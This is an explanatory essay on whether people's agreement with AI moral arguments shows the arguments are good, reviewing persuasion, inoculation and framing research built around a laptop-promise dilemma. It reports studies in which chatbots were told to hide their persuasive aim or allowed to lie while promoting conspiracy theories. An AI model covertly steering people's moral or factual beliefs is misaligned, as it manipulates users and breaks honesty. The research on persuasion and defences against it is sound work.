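# Pairing AI moral arguments with equally strong counterarguments

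## Why agreement with a single AI argument is weak evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent case for almost any moral position, and people who read such a case often come to agree with it. Their agreement might mean that the position is good, or only that the argument was persuasively written. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers use pairing, in which they give the same people an equally strong argument for the opposite position and see who still agrees. The method draws on older research on persuasion and on newer experiments in which people are given AI arguments for both sides.

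In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue both sides of a small dilemma, in four sentences each. Someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would fetch $300 online. Should the seller keep the promise or take the better offer? The argument for selling online cited the fair market price, what an extra $100 could pay for, and the fact that the uncle would probably understand. The argument for keeping the promise cited trust, being someone whose word counts, and a satisfaction that the money could not match.

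Suppose a reader called Ruth starts out thinking that a promise to family settles the matter. She reads only the case for selling online, finds it sensible, and changes her mind.

"The seller may take the online offer" is a verdict, a claim about what is morally right, wrong, better or permitted in a stated case. Ruth's stated agreement after considering it is an endorsement. She gave it under one-sided exposure, because she heard arguments for only one side. In a balanced exchange, she would have heard both sides under equal conditions, each from an advocate trying to win. A chatbot that mentions the uncle's feelings in passing before recommending the sale does not provide a balanced exchange.

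### A chatbot that pushes ratings both ways

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) bears on how easily a chatbot can produce an endorsement like Ruth's and whether it matters which side the chatbot takes. In this University of Hong Kong study, 53 young adults rated eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it made small talk about things like cats and dogs. Participants rated the case again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the cases once more about two weeks later.

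The first rating determined which side the chatbot argued. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, citing the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of repairing the harm. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, citing foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. At exactly 5, the side was chosen at random. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to reveal which way it was pushing, and they did not tell the participants either.

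Among the 26 people who had met the chatbot in both roles and came back for the follow-up, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.67 two weeks later. After it argued for leniency, their average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and was 6.97 two weeks later. Among all 47 people who came back, the drop after the argument for leniency was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the chat. Ratings in the small-talk rounds barely changed.

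Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that the influence went unnoticed, though this evidence is rather indirect. Knowing about the influence does seem to help people resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw the chatbot's persuasive instructions before the conversation. The researchers estimate that this reduced persuasion on all 60 UK policy issues in the study.

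The sample was small, at 53 people from one university, but the way the chatbot chose its side is a bigger worry. Someone who gives the manager a 3 today might have given her a 4 on another day, so if a researcher selects ratings because they are low, the next ones will tend to be higher even without persuasion. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The Hong Kong chatbot pushed nearly every rating towards the middle of the scale, the direction regression would have moved it anyway.

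Teng and colleagues respond to the regression objection by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below, then comparing each group with the persuaded ratings that started on the same side. Over the five minutes of conversation, the small-talk ratings did not change significantly on either side, while the persuaded ratings moved (p = 0.008 towards strictness, p = 0.045 towards leniency). Regression alone is therefore a poor explanation of the immediate shift, though the p-value for leniency is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

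The evidence for the two-week claim is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the small-talk ratings that had started high fell, although nobody had argued for leniency, while the persuaded ratings stayed about the same. The researchers interpreted this as persistence, but it looks at least as much like the unpersuaded ratings catching up. On the strict side, the same comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). People in the small-talk rounds also did not spend five minutes thinking about the case, so some of the shift may come from reflection rather than advocacy, and no reanalysis can separate the two.

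### When chance decides the side

Randomly choosing which side the AI argues solves the regression problem. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, did this with a much harsher dilemma than the laptop one. They asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each participant read one piece of advice, for or against pushing, before judging. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70 percent thought it was right, compared with 27 percent when ChatGPT argued against it.

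When Krügel and colleagues removed the argument and left only the recommendation, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Crediting the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT changed little. The advice dated from December 2022, and the researchers counted only people who correctly recalled what it recommended. That may exaggerate the effect somewhat, but it is unlikely to fully explain a gap of more than 40 points.

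Landes and colleagues investigated whether people follow such advice because they weigh the reasons or because they defer to the recommendation. Their first study gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas, the laptop among them. Participants who read the self-interested advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than those who read the altruistic advice. Half of the participants believed the text came from ChatGPT, and half believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. They rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed both about equally.

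In the second study, 490 people judged either the laptop case or one about a used car, tried out "AdviceAI" (actually GPT-4o), and then saw its advice on the case they had judged. For half of them, the researchers had told the model to be useless. When asked what to do about teammates who don't pull their weight, for example, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated this version very badly, but the researchers detected no loss in its power to persuade them on the dilemma. Among people who had used the competent version, the selfish advice moved answers about 18 points one way and the altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way. Because each person answered before and after the advice, and chance decided which side it took, this study demonstrates two-way moral persuasion more cleanly than the Hong Kong one.

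In the third study, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues used only the selfish recommendation and varied the text that came with it. One group got the original reasons. A second got a neutral retelling of the dilemma, padded to the same length. A third got nonsensical reasons about sentient laptops that resent a low price and fortune-telling squirrels that approve of the sale. As far as the study could tell, the original reasons were no more persuasive than giving no reasons. The nonsensical reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the recommendation, but the researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

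One paper concludes that people defer to AI moral advice as long as it "seems good enough". I would not rely heavily on this conclusion, because the evidence does not fully support it.

The text without reasons repeated both prices, so anyone could see the extra $100. The published averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons and 7 without, a difference too small for a study of this size to separate from chance. Reasons may have some effect in harder cases. But the study casts doubt on the assumption that people who agree with an argument have been persuaded by it. Participants who got the good reasons were more likely to report that these had made them rethink, yet their answers had not moved measurably further than those of participants who got no reasons.

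### Newer models, and questions with an answer

The models in these moral experiments are old, and newer ones are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions on UK policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

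Nobody can check who ended up with the right answer about the laptop, but conspiracy theories are easier to check. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Standard GPT-4o, with permission to lie, still raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

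In the same work, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate claims. Its power to promote the theories dropped to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them stayed at about 11. But this remedy works on claims of fact, and the laptop dilemma contains few of them. A fact-checker could check what GPT-4o wrote for either side and find hardly anything false.

### What follows from persuasion in both directions

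An argument's merit is easy to confuse with its persuasive effect. Merit is how much the argument supports its conclusion, while persuasive effect is how far it moves opinion in a given population when heard alone. Ruth's endorsement is a sign of persuasive effect, but whether it is also a sign of merit depends on what she would have said after reading the other four sentences.

If an advocate can win agreement for either side, agreement is weak evidence of which side is right. In the bridge experiment, 70 percent of readers endorsed ChatGPT's verdict when it argued for pushing. When it argued against pushing, 73 percent endorsed that verdict, counting everyone who did not think pushing was right. When it gave recommendations without arguments, the figure was 77 percent for both verdicts. Readers were about equally likely to agree with either of two contradictory verdicts, so someone who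 learns only that a reader agreed with ChatGPT learns almost nothing about whether pushing is right.

The chatbot may normally pick its side because the better reasons favour it, not by coin toss. If so, its recommendation of the online sale is evidence, but Ruth's agreement adds little to that evidence. If a hundred readers endorse a verdict mostly because the model recommended it, their answers amount to one opinion repeated a hundred times, and a survey that reports them as a hundred independent judgments is badly misleading.

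Agreement is still some evidence. The squirrel argument persuaded nobody on average, so an endorsement at least suggests that an argument met a minimal standard. Group averages also hide differences between people. Krügel and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so their two groups should be alike. Since the agreement rates of 70 and 73 percent add up to 143, at least 43 percent of such readers would have endorsed whichever verdict ChatGPT argued for (leaving sampling error aside), and at most 70 percent would have. The remaining 30 to 57 percent would have rejected at least one of the two verdicts when ChatGPT argued for it, and many of them presumably had a view of the case that one argument could not change.

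We can't tell which kind of reader Ruth is, because she has only heard the case for selling online. The next step is to let her hear the uncle's case from an equally able advocate and then ask her again. If she still thinks the seller may take the $300, her view is a surviving endorsement, meaning one she holds after a balanced exchange. Is that better evidence for the verdict than her agreement after hearing one side?

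## How a counterargument can strengthen the original case

Ruth still needs to hear the uncle's case. The model that argued for the online sale could present it too, admitting that a promise counts for something but explaining why the extra $100 counts for more. Many readers would call the result balanced. Psychologists have studied messages like this since the Second World War, and their experiments suggest that an advocate who raises an objection and answers it wins slightly more agreement than one who ignores it. People who have heard the answer also tend to be harder to persuade of the other side later.

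### From wartime radio to counterpropaganda

In early 1945, with Germany close to defeat, the US Army worried that its soldiers would expect a quick victory over Japan as well. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) describes an experiment in which soldiers heard one of two radio programmes. Both concluded that beating Japan would take at least two more years. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, while the other gave the same reasons and also mentioned opposing points, such as the strength of the American navy.

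On average, the two versions changed opinions about equally. But the two-sided version had more effect on soldiers who had expected a short war and on those who had finished high school, while the one-sided version had more effect on soldiers who already expected a long war and on those who had left school earlier. The Army could use these results to decide which programme to play to which soldiers.

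Lumsdaine and Janis tested what happens to such opinions when somebody argues back. In their experiment, published in 1953, students heard either a one-sided or a two-sided version of a programme claiming that the Soviet Union would not have large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. A week later, some of the students heard a second programme that argued the opposite. The two versions had worked about equally well among students who heard no reply. Among those who did hear one, the effect of the one-sided version had nearly vanished, while most of the effect of the two-sided version remained.

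Many of the students kept their view after hearing both sides, but this only resembles surviving endorsement, because the exchange was not balanced. The first programme had covered some of the opposing points before the opponent could make them, and the opponent had no chance to do the same. Whether the students kept their view depended heavily on how the first broadcaster had written the script. Their keeping it was no sign that the forecast was right, and the forecast looked much worse after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

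### Raising an objection and answering it

The early studies treated two-sided messages as a single category, but some of these messages rebut the opposing argument and others only state it. The first kind is called refutational and the second nonrefutational.

In the laptop case, a nonrefutational message for selling online might read: "You did promise your uncle, and he is counting on it. The laptop is worth $300, and you could use the money." A refutational message would also give the reader a reason to stop worrying about the uncle, by adding that he agreed to $200 without knowing the market price and would not want a relative to lose $100 for his sake.

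Whether a two-sided message refutes the counterargument turned out to matter more than the audience's starting opinion, which had seemed important in the wartime study. Allen (1991), in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, pooled the experiments available at the time. Refutational two-sided messages were consistently the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational two-sided messages. Allen also tested the idea that two-sided messages work on hostile audiences and one-sided messages on friendly ones, but the pooled results did not fit it.

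A pooled ranking could be an accident of which topics researchers chose for each kind of message. Allen and colleagues (1990) had already guarded against this in *Testing a model of message sidedness* by comparing all three kinds directly across 17 messages, and they found the same order.

O'Keefe later measured the differences in a larger review, published in 1999, and summarised the results in a conference paper, *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002). Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Nonrefutational messages were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies. That penalty applies outside advertising, but an advertiser who admits a small flaw in a product does not seem to lose customers by it.

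These correlations are small. If half of all readers agreed with a message overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54 percent agreed after the refutational version and 46 percent after the one-sided version. With a nonrefutational version, about 47.5 percent would agree, compared with 52.5 percent for the one-sided version.

The averages also hide large differences between studies. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The typical choice made a difference of about 0.10. The average difference between one-sided and two-sided messages was practically zero (−0.002, over 107 studies and 20,111 participants) when refutational and nonrefutational two-sided messages were counted together.

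The prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study should fall 95 percent of the time, is more useful for anyone planning a study. For sidedness it runs from −0.277 to 0.273. In the example above, the next two-sided message might lose 28 points of agreement compared with its one-sided version, or gain 27. Some of that spread comes from mixing the two kinds of message, which shift agreement in opposite directions. But O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at results under specified conditions, such as the type of message or audience, and 90 of the 93 intervals still included both gains and losses.

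So answering an objection helps an argument slightly on average, but nobody can say in advance that it will help a particular AI argument. These figures compare one persuasive message with another. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that two messages can both be very effective and still hardly differ, so the small correlations are compatible with the large shifts that AI arguments produced in the bridge and laptop experiments.

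O'Keefe finds the sidedness results encouraging because speakers who answer objections, as theorists of argument say a responsible speaker should, lose nothing by it. This suggests a fair reply to anyone who worries about AI models that rebut objections, which is that readers may agree more because the argument is better. An argument that deals with a real difficulty has more merit than one that ignores it, and readers ought to notice.

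That reply depends on which objection the advocate answers. Someone who wants to win will naturally pick an objection that has a good answer and word it to suit that answer. Readers see the objection answered and may conclude that the advocate has considered the other side, because nothing in the text shows that an able opponent would have raised a different one. The studies behind the correlation of 0.08 measured persuasion but did not separate the effect of good answers from the effect of appearing fair.

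### McGuire's experiments on unchallenged beliefs

Lumsdaine and Janis had shown that a two-sided message can protect an opinion, but not why. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed an answer by comparing opinions to bodies. A person raised in a germ-free environment may look healthy but fall ill at the first infection. Similarly, someone who has never heard a belief questioned may hold it confidently but not know how to defend it. Hearing an opposing argument too weak to change the person's mind might stimulate defences, as a vaccine does. Psychologists call this inoculation.

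The theory applied best to what McGuire called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear them attacked. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) used four truisms about health: that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year, that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis, and that penicillin has been a great benefit to mankind.

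His 168 students believed they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for government recruitment. They read short passages and underlined the key clause in each paragraph, which made them pay attention without suspecting that anyone wanted to persuade them. Some passages, about 600 words long, defended one of the truisms. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief, for example that yearly visits to the doctor catch illnesses early. Instead of giving reasons for the belief, a refutational defence mentioned two objections, for example that yearly visits would swamp the clinics, and rebutted them in detail.

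The students then read the attack, also 600 words long, which argued two objections to the truism as forcefully as possible. In some conditions the students had just seen these objections rebutted, and in others the objections were new, for example that yearly check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs. At the end of the session the students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. McGuire also ran conditions in which the defence came after the attack, and the order made little difference.

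Students who had read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44. The table shows the averages for students who read the defence and then an attack.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack with the rebutted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive and refutational | 11.51 | 11.25 |

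When students had no defence, a single page of argument lowered their belief in something they had considered obvious by two and a half points. Supporting reasons alone barely helped. Students who had seen objections rebutted were almost unmoved when the attack repeated those objections, but new objections moved them as much as students with no defence. Only supporting reasons and rebuttals together gave substantial protection against both kinds of attack.

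Before any attack, the supportive defence raised belief to 13.48, while the refutational defence did not raise it. A researcher who measured endorsement only then would have judged the supportive message stronger, although it gave the least protection later. How firmly people agree just after reading an argument is therefore a poor guide to how well their agreement will withstand a later attack.

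The failure against new objections was a surprise, because earlier experiments had found the opposite. In *The Generality of Immunity to Persuasion Produced by Pre-exposure to Weakened Counterarguments*, Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) found that rebutting some objections to a truism also protected it against others, though less than against the same ones. In the earlier work, the attack came two days or a week after the defence, whereas in the new experiment it followed at once. McGuire suspected that the students had needed that time. They learned from the rebuttal that their belief was open to challenge, and might have looked for their own reasons to support it over the following days.

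He also warned against applying the results to questions that people already know to be controversial. Someone who expects disagreement has less need of a shock and may welcome supporting reasons. In Ruth's moral dilemma, the belief she began with, "You should keep your promises to your family," looks rather like a truism. She had probably never had to defend it, and she dropped it after four sentences, much as McGuire's students became less sure about brushing their teeth. Her new view, that the seller may take the online offer, is a claim she would expect people to dispute. Inoculation might therefore work differently on her new view than on the one she gave up.

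### Threat, then practice at answering

Researchers usually explain inoculation in two steps. The first is threat, the realisation that one's belief could come under attack, which gives a person a motive to defend it. The second is practice. By reading or composing a rebuttal, the person learns how to answer such an objection and can produce other answers when the real attack comes. Together, these steps would explain why the protection can extend to arguments that nobody has rebutted yet.

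Half a century of experiments supports the effect better than the explanation for it. In 2010, Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people resisted the later attack better than untreated people by 0.43 standard deviations, which puts the average inoculated person ahead of about two thirds of the untreated group. Their advantage over people who had read only supportive messages was about half as large, at 0.22.

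Banas and Rains found no reliable difference between attacks that repeated the rebutted objections and attacks that used new ones. McGuire's 1961 result, in which the protection disappeared, therefore looks like an exception. His explanation for it looks doubtful too, because resistance in the pooled studies was about as strong immediately after the treatment as after a moderate delay. Treatments that made people feel more threatened did not produce significantly more resistance, although threat is supposed to start the process that builds it.

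There is somewhat better evidence that practice at answering counterarguments helps people hold on to their views. *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) describes an experiment in which people received an inoculation message on one topic and then faced arguments against their views on three others. On two of the three, they changed their minds less than people who had received no such message. They also felt more threatened and argued back more, and arguing back seemed to be the main reason for the protection.

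If that is right, resistance can spread well beyond the objection that caused it. A reader who has watched an AI model dismiss one complaint about broken promises may be readier to dismiss the next, whether or not it deserves dismissal. The reader has learned a habit of answering objections, which can help defend any belief, sound or unsound. McGuire made sure to tell his students afterwards that he had written both the attacks and the defences as propaganda, without regard for the evidence.

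### Inoculating people against persuasive AI

In recent years researchers have mostly used inoculation against false news, teaching people to recognise manipulative techniques before they meet them. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a 90-second video in YouTube's advertising slots showed about 5.4 million users weakened examples of scapegoating, false dichotomies and emotional language. The paper applies the same idea to AI literacy, arguing that people need to experience how AI models fail because learning about the failures as facts does not build resistance.

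Recognising manipulation does not always help people judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that alerts users to manipulation by chatbots, reviews the evidence. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. However, in five studies with 7,286 participants, people who had learned about emotional manipulation got better at spotting it but not at telling true from false, unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Nearly all of this research used static posts and articles. The results may not carry over to chatbots, which mix helpful and manipulative remarks in one conversation and respond to what the user says.

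*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tutorial could help people resist AI persuasion. In the tutorial, people play the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers, and choosing the response that earns the higher reward. They also see how a model comes to produce emotional appeals. Afterwards, each of the 274 participants dealt with an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel. Those who had done the tutorial had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded than those who had watched a video on the history of AI.

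The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it is unclear how selectively participants resisted. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity one. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no cause, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that participants responded to the ethics of the request. But that comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay, and the tutorial may have changed who refused, so the remaining groups may not be comparable.

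In the larger study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants in a short paragraph that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. All 3,208 Americans in the two experiments then talked with a model that tried to change their political views. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 questions from a national election survey in the other.

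The warning cut the change in opinion by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI in general. The work has not yet gone through peer review, and the model usually argued against whatever view the participant already held, so the raw shifts partly reflect regression to the mean. But Orchinik and Rand assigned the warning at random, so the comparison between warned and unwarned participants is still sound. The warning's effect also fits the earlier finding that people who see a chatbot's persuasive instructions are harder to persuade.

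In McGuire's terms, the warning supplied a threat but no refutation. It didn't mention housing or any other political question, and it contained no argument to rebut. Yet about half of the persuasion disappeared, even though the people who kept their opinions had learned no new reasons for them.

This helps anyone trying to protect voters from manipulation, but it complicates the study of moral arguments. When a participant hears the case for one side, then the case for the other, and does not change her mind, she may be resisting because she realised by the time the second AI model began that somebody was trying to persuade her, rather than because of the quality of either case. A researcher who mentions the persuasive purpose only before the second argument would make this problem worse and give an advantage to whichever side went first.

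### A weak and a strong objection to selling the laptop

All this makes a difference to what Ruth's final answer is worth. Suppose that the model which persuaded her now adds a paragraph about the other side:

"Some people would say that you should sell to your uncle because keeping your word will give you a warm feeling. But a warm feeling fades, and your uncle will soon forget the whole business. The $100 will still be there."

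This is a weak objection with a rebuttal attached. It treats the promise as a source of pleasure for the seller, so the only question left is whether $100 buys more pleasure. (GPT-4o's case for keeping the promise included a similar point.) Ruth agrees that the feeling isn't worth $100. If someone now asks whether she has considered the other side, she will sincerely say yes.

An advocate who wanted the uncle to win would argue differently: "Your uncle stopped looking for a laptop because he had your word. A promise to sell at $200 is useful to him only if it holds when someone else offers more, since nobody needs protection from lower offers. If a better offer releases you, then you only quoted him a price and never promised to sell at it."

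That objection targets the weakest point in the case for selling online. Pointing to the uncle's good nature does not answer it, and neither does pointing to the market price, because the promise was meant to rule out price as a consideration. The seller could reply that people do not intend small family promises to bind so tightly, or could phone the uncle and ask him to release her. But Ruth would have to think of such a reply or hear it from someone, and she might no longer agree with the sale.

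A study can mislead if it uses a weak counterargument. Suppose 70 of 100 readers endorse the online sale after hearing the case for it. One researcher then presents the weak objection, and 66 of the 70 still endorse the sale. Another presents the strong objection, and only 42 do. The first researcher could report that 94 percent of endorsements survived a counterargument, and the second that 60 percent did. Both studies used the same verdict and original argument, so the higher figure reflects only how easy the weak objection was to dismiss.

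A third researcher tries to be more thorough and presents both objections, the weak one with its rebuttal first and the strong one a few days later. If inoculation works here as it does elsewhere, more than 42 readers will still endorse the sale, perhaps 50. The added counterargument would make the test easier to pass, because readers who have already seen a weak version of the strong objection are better prepared to dismiss it. The extra eight would not have found an answer to it that the other readers missed.

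Nobody appears to have run this experiment with AI moral arguments, and the third result is the least certain. The pooled inoculation studies mostly concern beliefs that people held before the study, whereas Ruth formed hers a few minutes ago. A weak objection without a rebuttal also might not inoculate anyone, unless readers rebut it themselves. On average, mentioning an opposing argument without rebutting it slightly weakens a message. Inoculation isn't needed to explain the difference between 66 and 42, though, because a reader can hardly give up a verdict in response to an argument she hasn't seen.

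O'Keefe reports that good arguments generally persuade better than bad ones, and that the gap widens when people examine the arguments closely. An exchange that makes Ruth stop and think could therefore make her more sensitive to merit, provided that it gives her a strong objection to consider. If she sees only the weak objection, closer examination will make her more confident in the online sale, when it should have protected her from a one-sided argument.

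The only support for the other side of a question may be a warm feeling. A verdict that survives every weak objection may be correct, and someone who defends the roundness of the Earth will meet few strong ones. But we can't tell from how often a verdict survives whether there are no good objections or nobody has raised them, and researchers who compare strong and weak frames face the same difficulty. To find out, someone other than the model arguing for the sale has to look for the best argument for the uncle, and has to want him to get the laptop.

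## What happens when opposing messages compete

Once the uncle also has an advocate, Ruth faces two opposing messages. Political scientists have studied this kind of competition since the early 2000s, mostly with short arguments about public policy. When people read two equally strong opposing messages together, their average opinion usually ends up about where it would have been if they had read neither. People may have gone back to what they really think, or the effects of the two messages may just have canceled out.

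### Free speech or public safety

The standard example is a hate group that wants to hold a rally. One speaker tells the city that its commitment to free speech is at stake, and another warns that people could get hurt. Each is using a frame, a message that makes one consideration central to how people judge an issue. Most people already care about both free speech and public safety, so a frame only has to make one of them count for more.

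In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed students television news about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. Students who saw a report about the Klan's right to speak were more willing to allow its rallies than those who saw one about the danger of disorder. A follow-up experiment suggested that the framing worked by changing how important students thought freedom and order were. It hardly affected how readily ideas about these values came to mind.

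Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who ran many of the later experiments, describe an opinion as a weighted sum in their 2007 review *Framing Theory*:

opinion = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v stands for how good or bad the person thinks the rally is in one respect, and each w for how much that respect matters to her. The weights add up to 1. Suppose she scores the rally +3 for free speech and −3 for public safety, and gives free speech 60 percent of the weight. Her opinion is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = +0.6, which is mildly in favour. If a speaker persuades her to put 60 percent of the weight on safety, her opinion becomes −0.6, although she has learned nothing new about the rally.

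Real messages usually change the scores as well as the weights. Leeper and Slothuus, in their 2015 working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, argue that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. The strong case for the uncle used both, emphasizing the promise and adding the fact that he had stopped looking for a laptop.

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people whether they would let a hate group hold a political rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85 percent were in favour, compared with 45 percent when it stressed public safety. Many scholars took swings like this as a sign that the public has no real opinions and that politicians can supply them.

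Sniderman and Theriault blamed the experiments instead. Nearly all the studies had shown people one side, but politicians rarely get to frame an issue without an opponent framing it differently. When Sniderman and Theriault gave some respondents both frames, opinion moved back towards people's underlying values. Those who cared more about order tended to oppose the rally, and those who cared more about freedom tended to support it. They found a similar pattern for government spending on the poor, where one frame stressed the chance to get ahead and the other higher taxes.

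This is encouraging if pairing is meant to reveal what people really think, but the frames made the task easy. The argument for allowing the rally named the value behind it, free speech, so people who held that value only had to recognise it. Matching a value to a side is harder in Ruth's dilemma, because advocates for the sale and for the uncle could both claim to be defending fairness. Both rally frames were also good, so the experiment could not show what happens when one side has a much better message.

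### Strong frames against weak ones

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, directly tested competition between unequal messages. Their main issue was whether a local government should limit urban growth by restricting new building. In a pretest, a separate group of people rated how effective various arguments were, whether or not they agreed with them. Chong and Druckman used these ratings to pick a strong and a weak frame for each side.

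| Frame | Side | Rating in the pretest |
|---|---|---|
| Limits preserve open space | For limits | Strong |
| Denser towns build stronger communities | For limits | Weak |
| Limits raise the cost of housing | Against limits | Strong |
| The issue is too complicated for voters to decide | Against limits | Weak |

Adults and college students then read different combinations of these frames and gave their opinion of the limits. Some read no frame, as a baseline, and some read only one side. Others read both sides. For them, a strong frame might be paired with another strong frame or a weak one, and the two sides might have equal or unequal numbers of messages. A second experiment used the hate-group rally, with free speech and public safety as the strong frames.

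Strong frames moved opinion when presented alone, while weak ones had little effect. When people read equal numbers of strong frames from opposing sides, the effects roughly cancelled, and opinion stayed close to that of people who had read nothing. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong frame's side. Chong and Druckman found that strength mattered more than repetition, so a side gained little by making a weak argument twice. They concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it.

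They argue that a consideration affects a person's opinion only if the person understands it, it comes to mind, and it seems relevant. People who aren't trying very hard tend to rely on whatever the message has just brought to mind, without judging whether it is relevant. An opposing message gives them a reason to compare the two. Weak frames then lose the most influence, because they rarely seem relevant once people think about them.

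A weak opposing frame could even backfire. People who read it alongside a strong frame sometimes moved further towards the strong side than people who read the strong frame alone. Chong and Druckman call this a contrast effect, and they expected it mainly among people motivated to examine the arguments. Such a reader may reason that a side whose best argument is a complaint about voters probably has no case.

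In the laptop study imagined earlier, 70 of 100 readers endorsed the online sale after hearing the case for it. If the case for the uncle is a weak appeal to warm feelings and it backfires, 74 readers might endorse the sale after hearing both sides. The researcher would then report that a balanced exchange had strengthened support for the verdict, when readers had actually been reacting to the weak case for the uncle.

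"Strong" in these experiments means only that people in a pretest rated the argument as effective. This partly avoids circularity, because the raters were not the people whose opinions the arguments later changed. But the ratings don't measure whether an argument is sound, and a strong argument can appeal to a groundless fear. The argument that the rules on urban growth were too complicated for voters would have been rated weak even if it were true.

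### The size of the effect under competition

One research team's results on two issues could be unusual, so pooled evidence helps. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. Across contexts, they found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. By convention, a medium effect is around half a standard deviation. In more realistic studies, where people also encountered a competing frame, the effects were small. Effects on behaviour were negligible.

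An effect of half a standard deviation puts the average person who read a frame ahead of 69 percent of the comparison group. A small effect, conventionally around a fifth of a standard deviation, would put that person ahead of 58 percent. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. So competition seems to remove much of a frame's influence, though a little remains on average.

The average effect under competition probably combines different kinds of contests. If half the studies had perfectly matched frames that cancelled completely, the average effect in the other half would have to be twice the overall average. Researchers therefore can't use the pooled result to predict how much influence a particular argument will keep against a particular reply.

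Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens seem more competent than some scholars had thought. This seems a reasonable reading of the weak effects on behaviour, since people who change their answer to a survey question may still not act on it. It is a more doubtful reading of the results on competing messages. If people are swayed by each message they read, two equally strong messages on opposite sides will also leave the average opinion unchanged, so we would expect a small net effect from both thoughtful readers and very suggestible ones.

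The same ambiguity affects experiments on logically equivalent wordings, though there it is clearer what a competent reader should do. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. 72 percent of respondents preferred a programme that would certainly "save" 200 of them to a gamble, but only 22 percent preferred it when it was described as meaning that 400 would "die". The outcomes are identical, so anyone who changes their answer has made a mistake.

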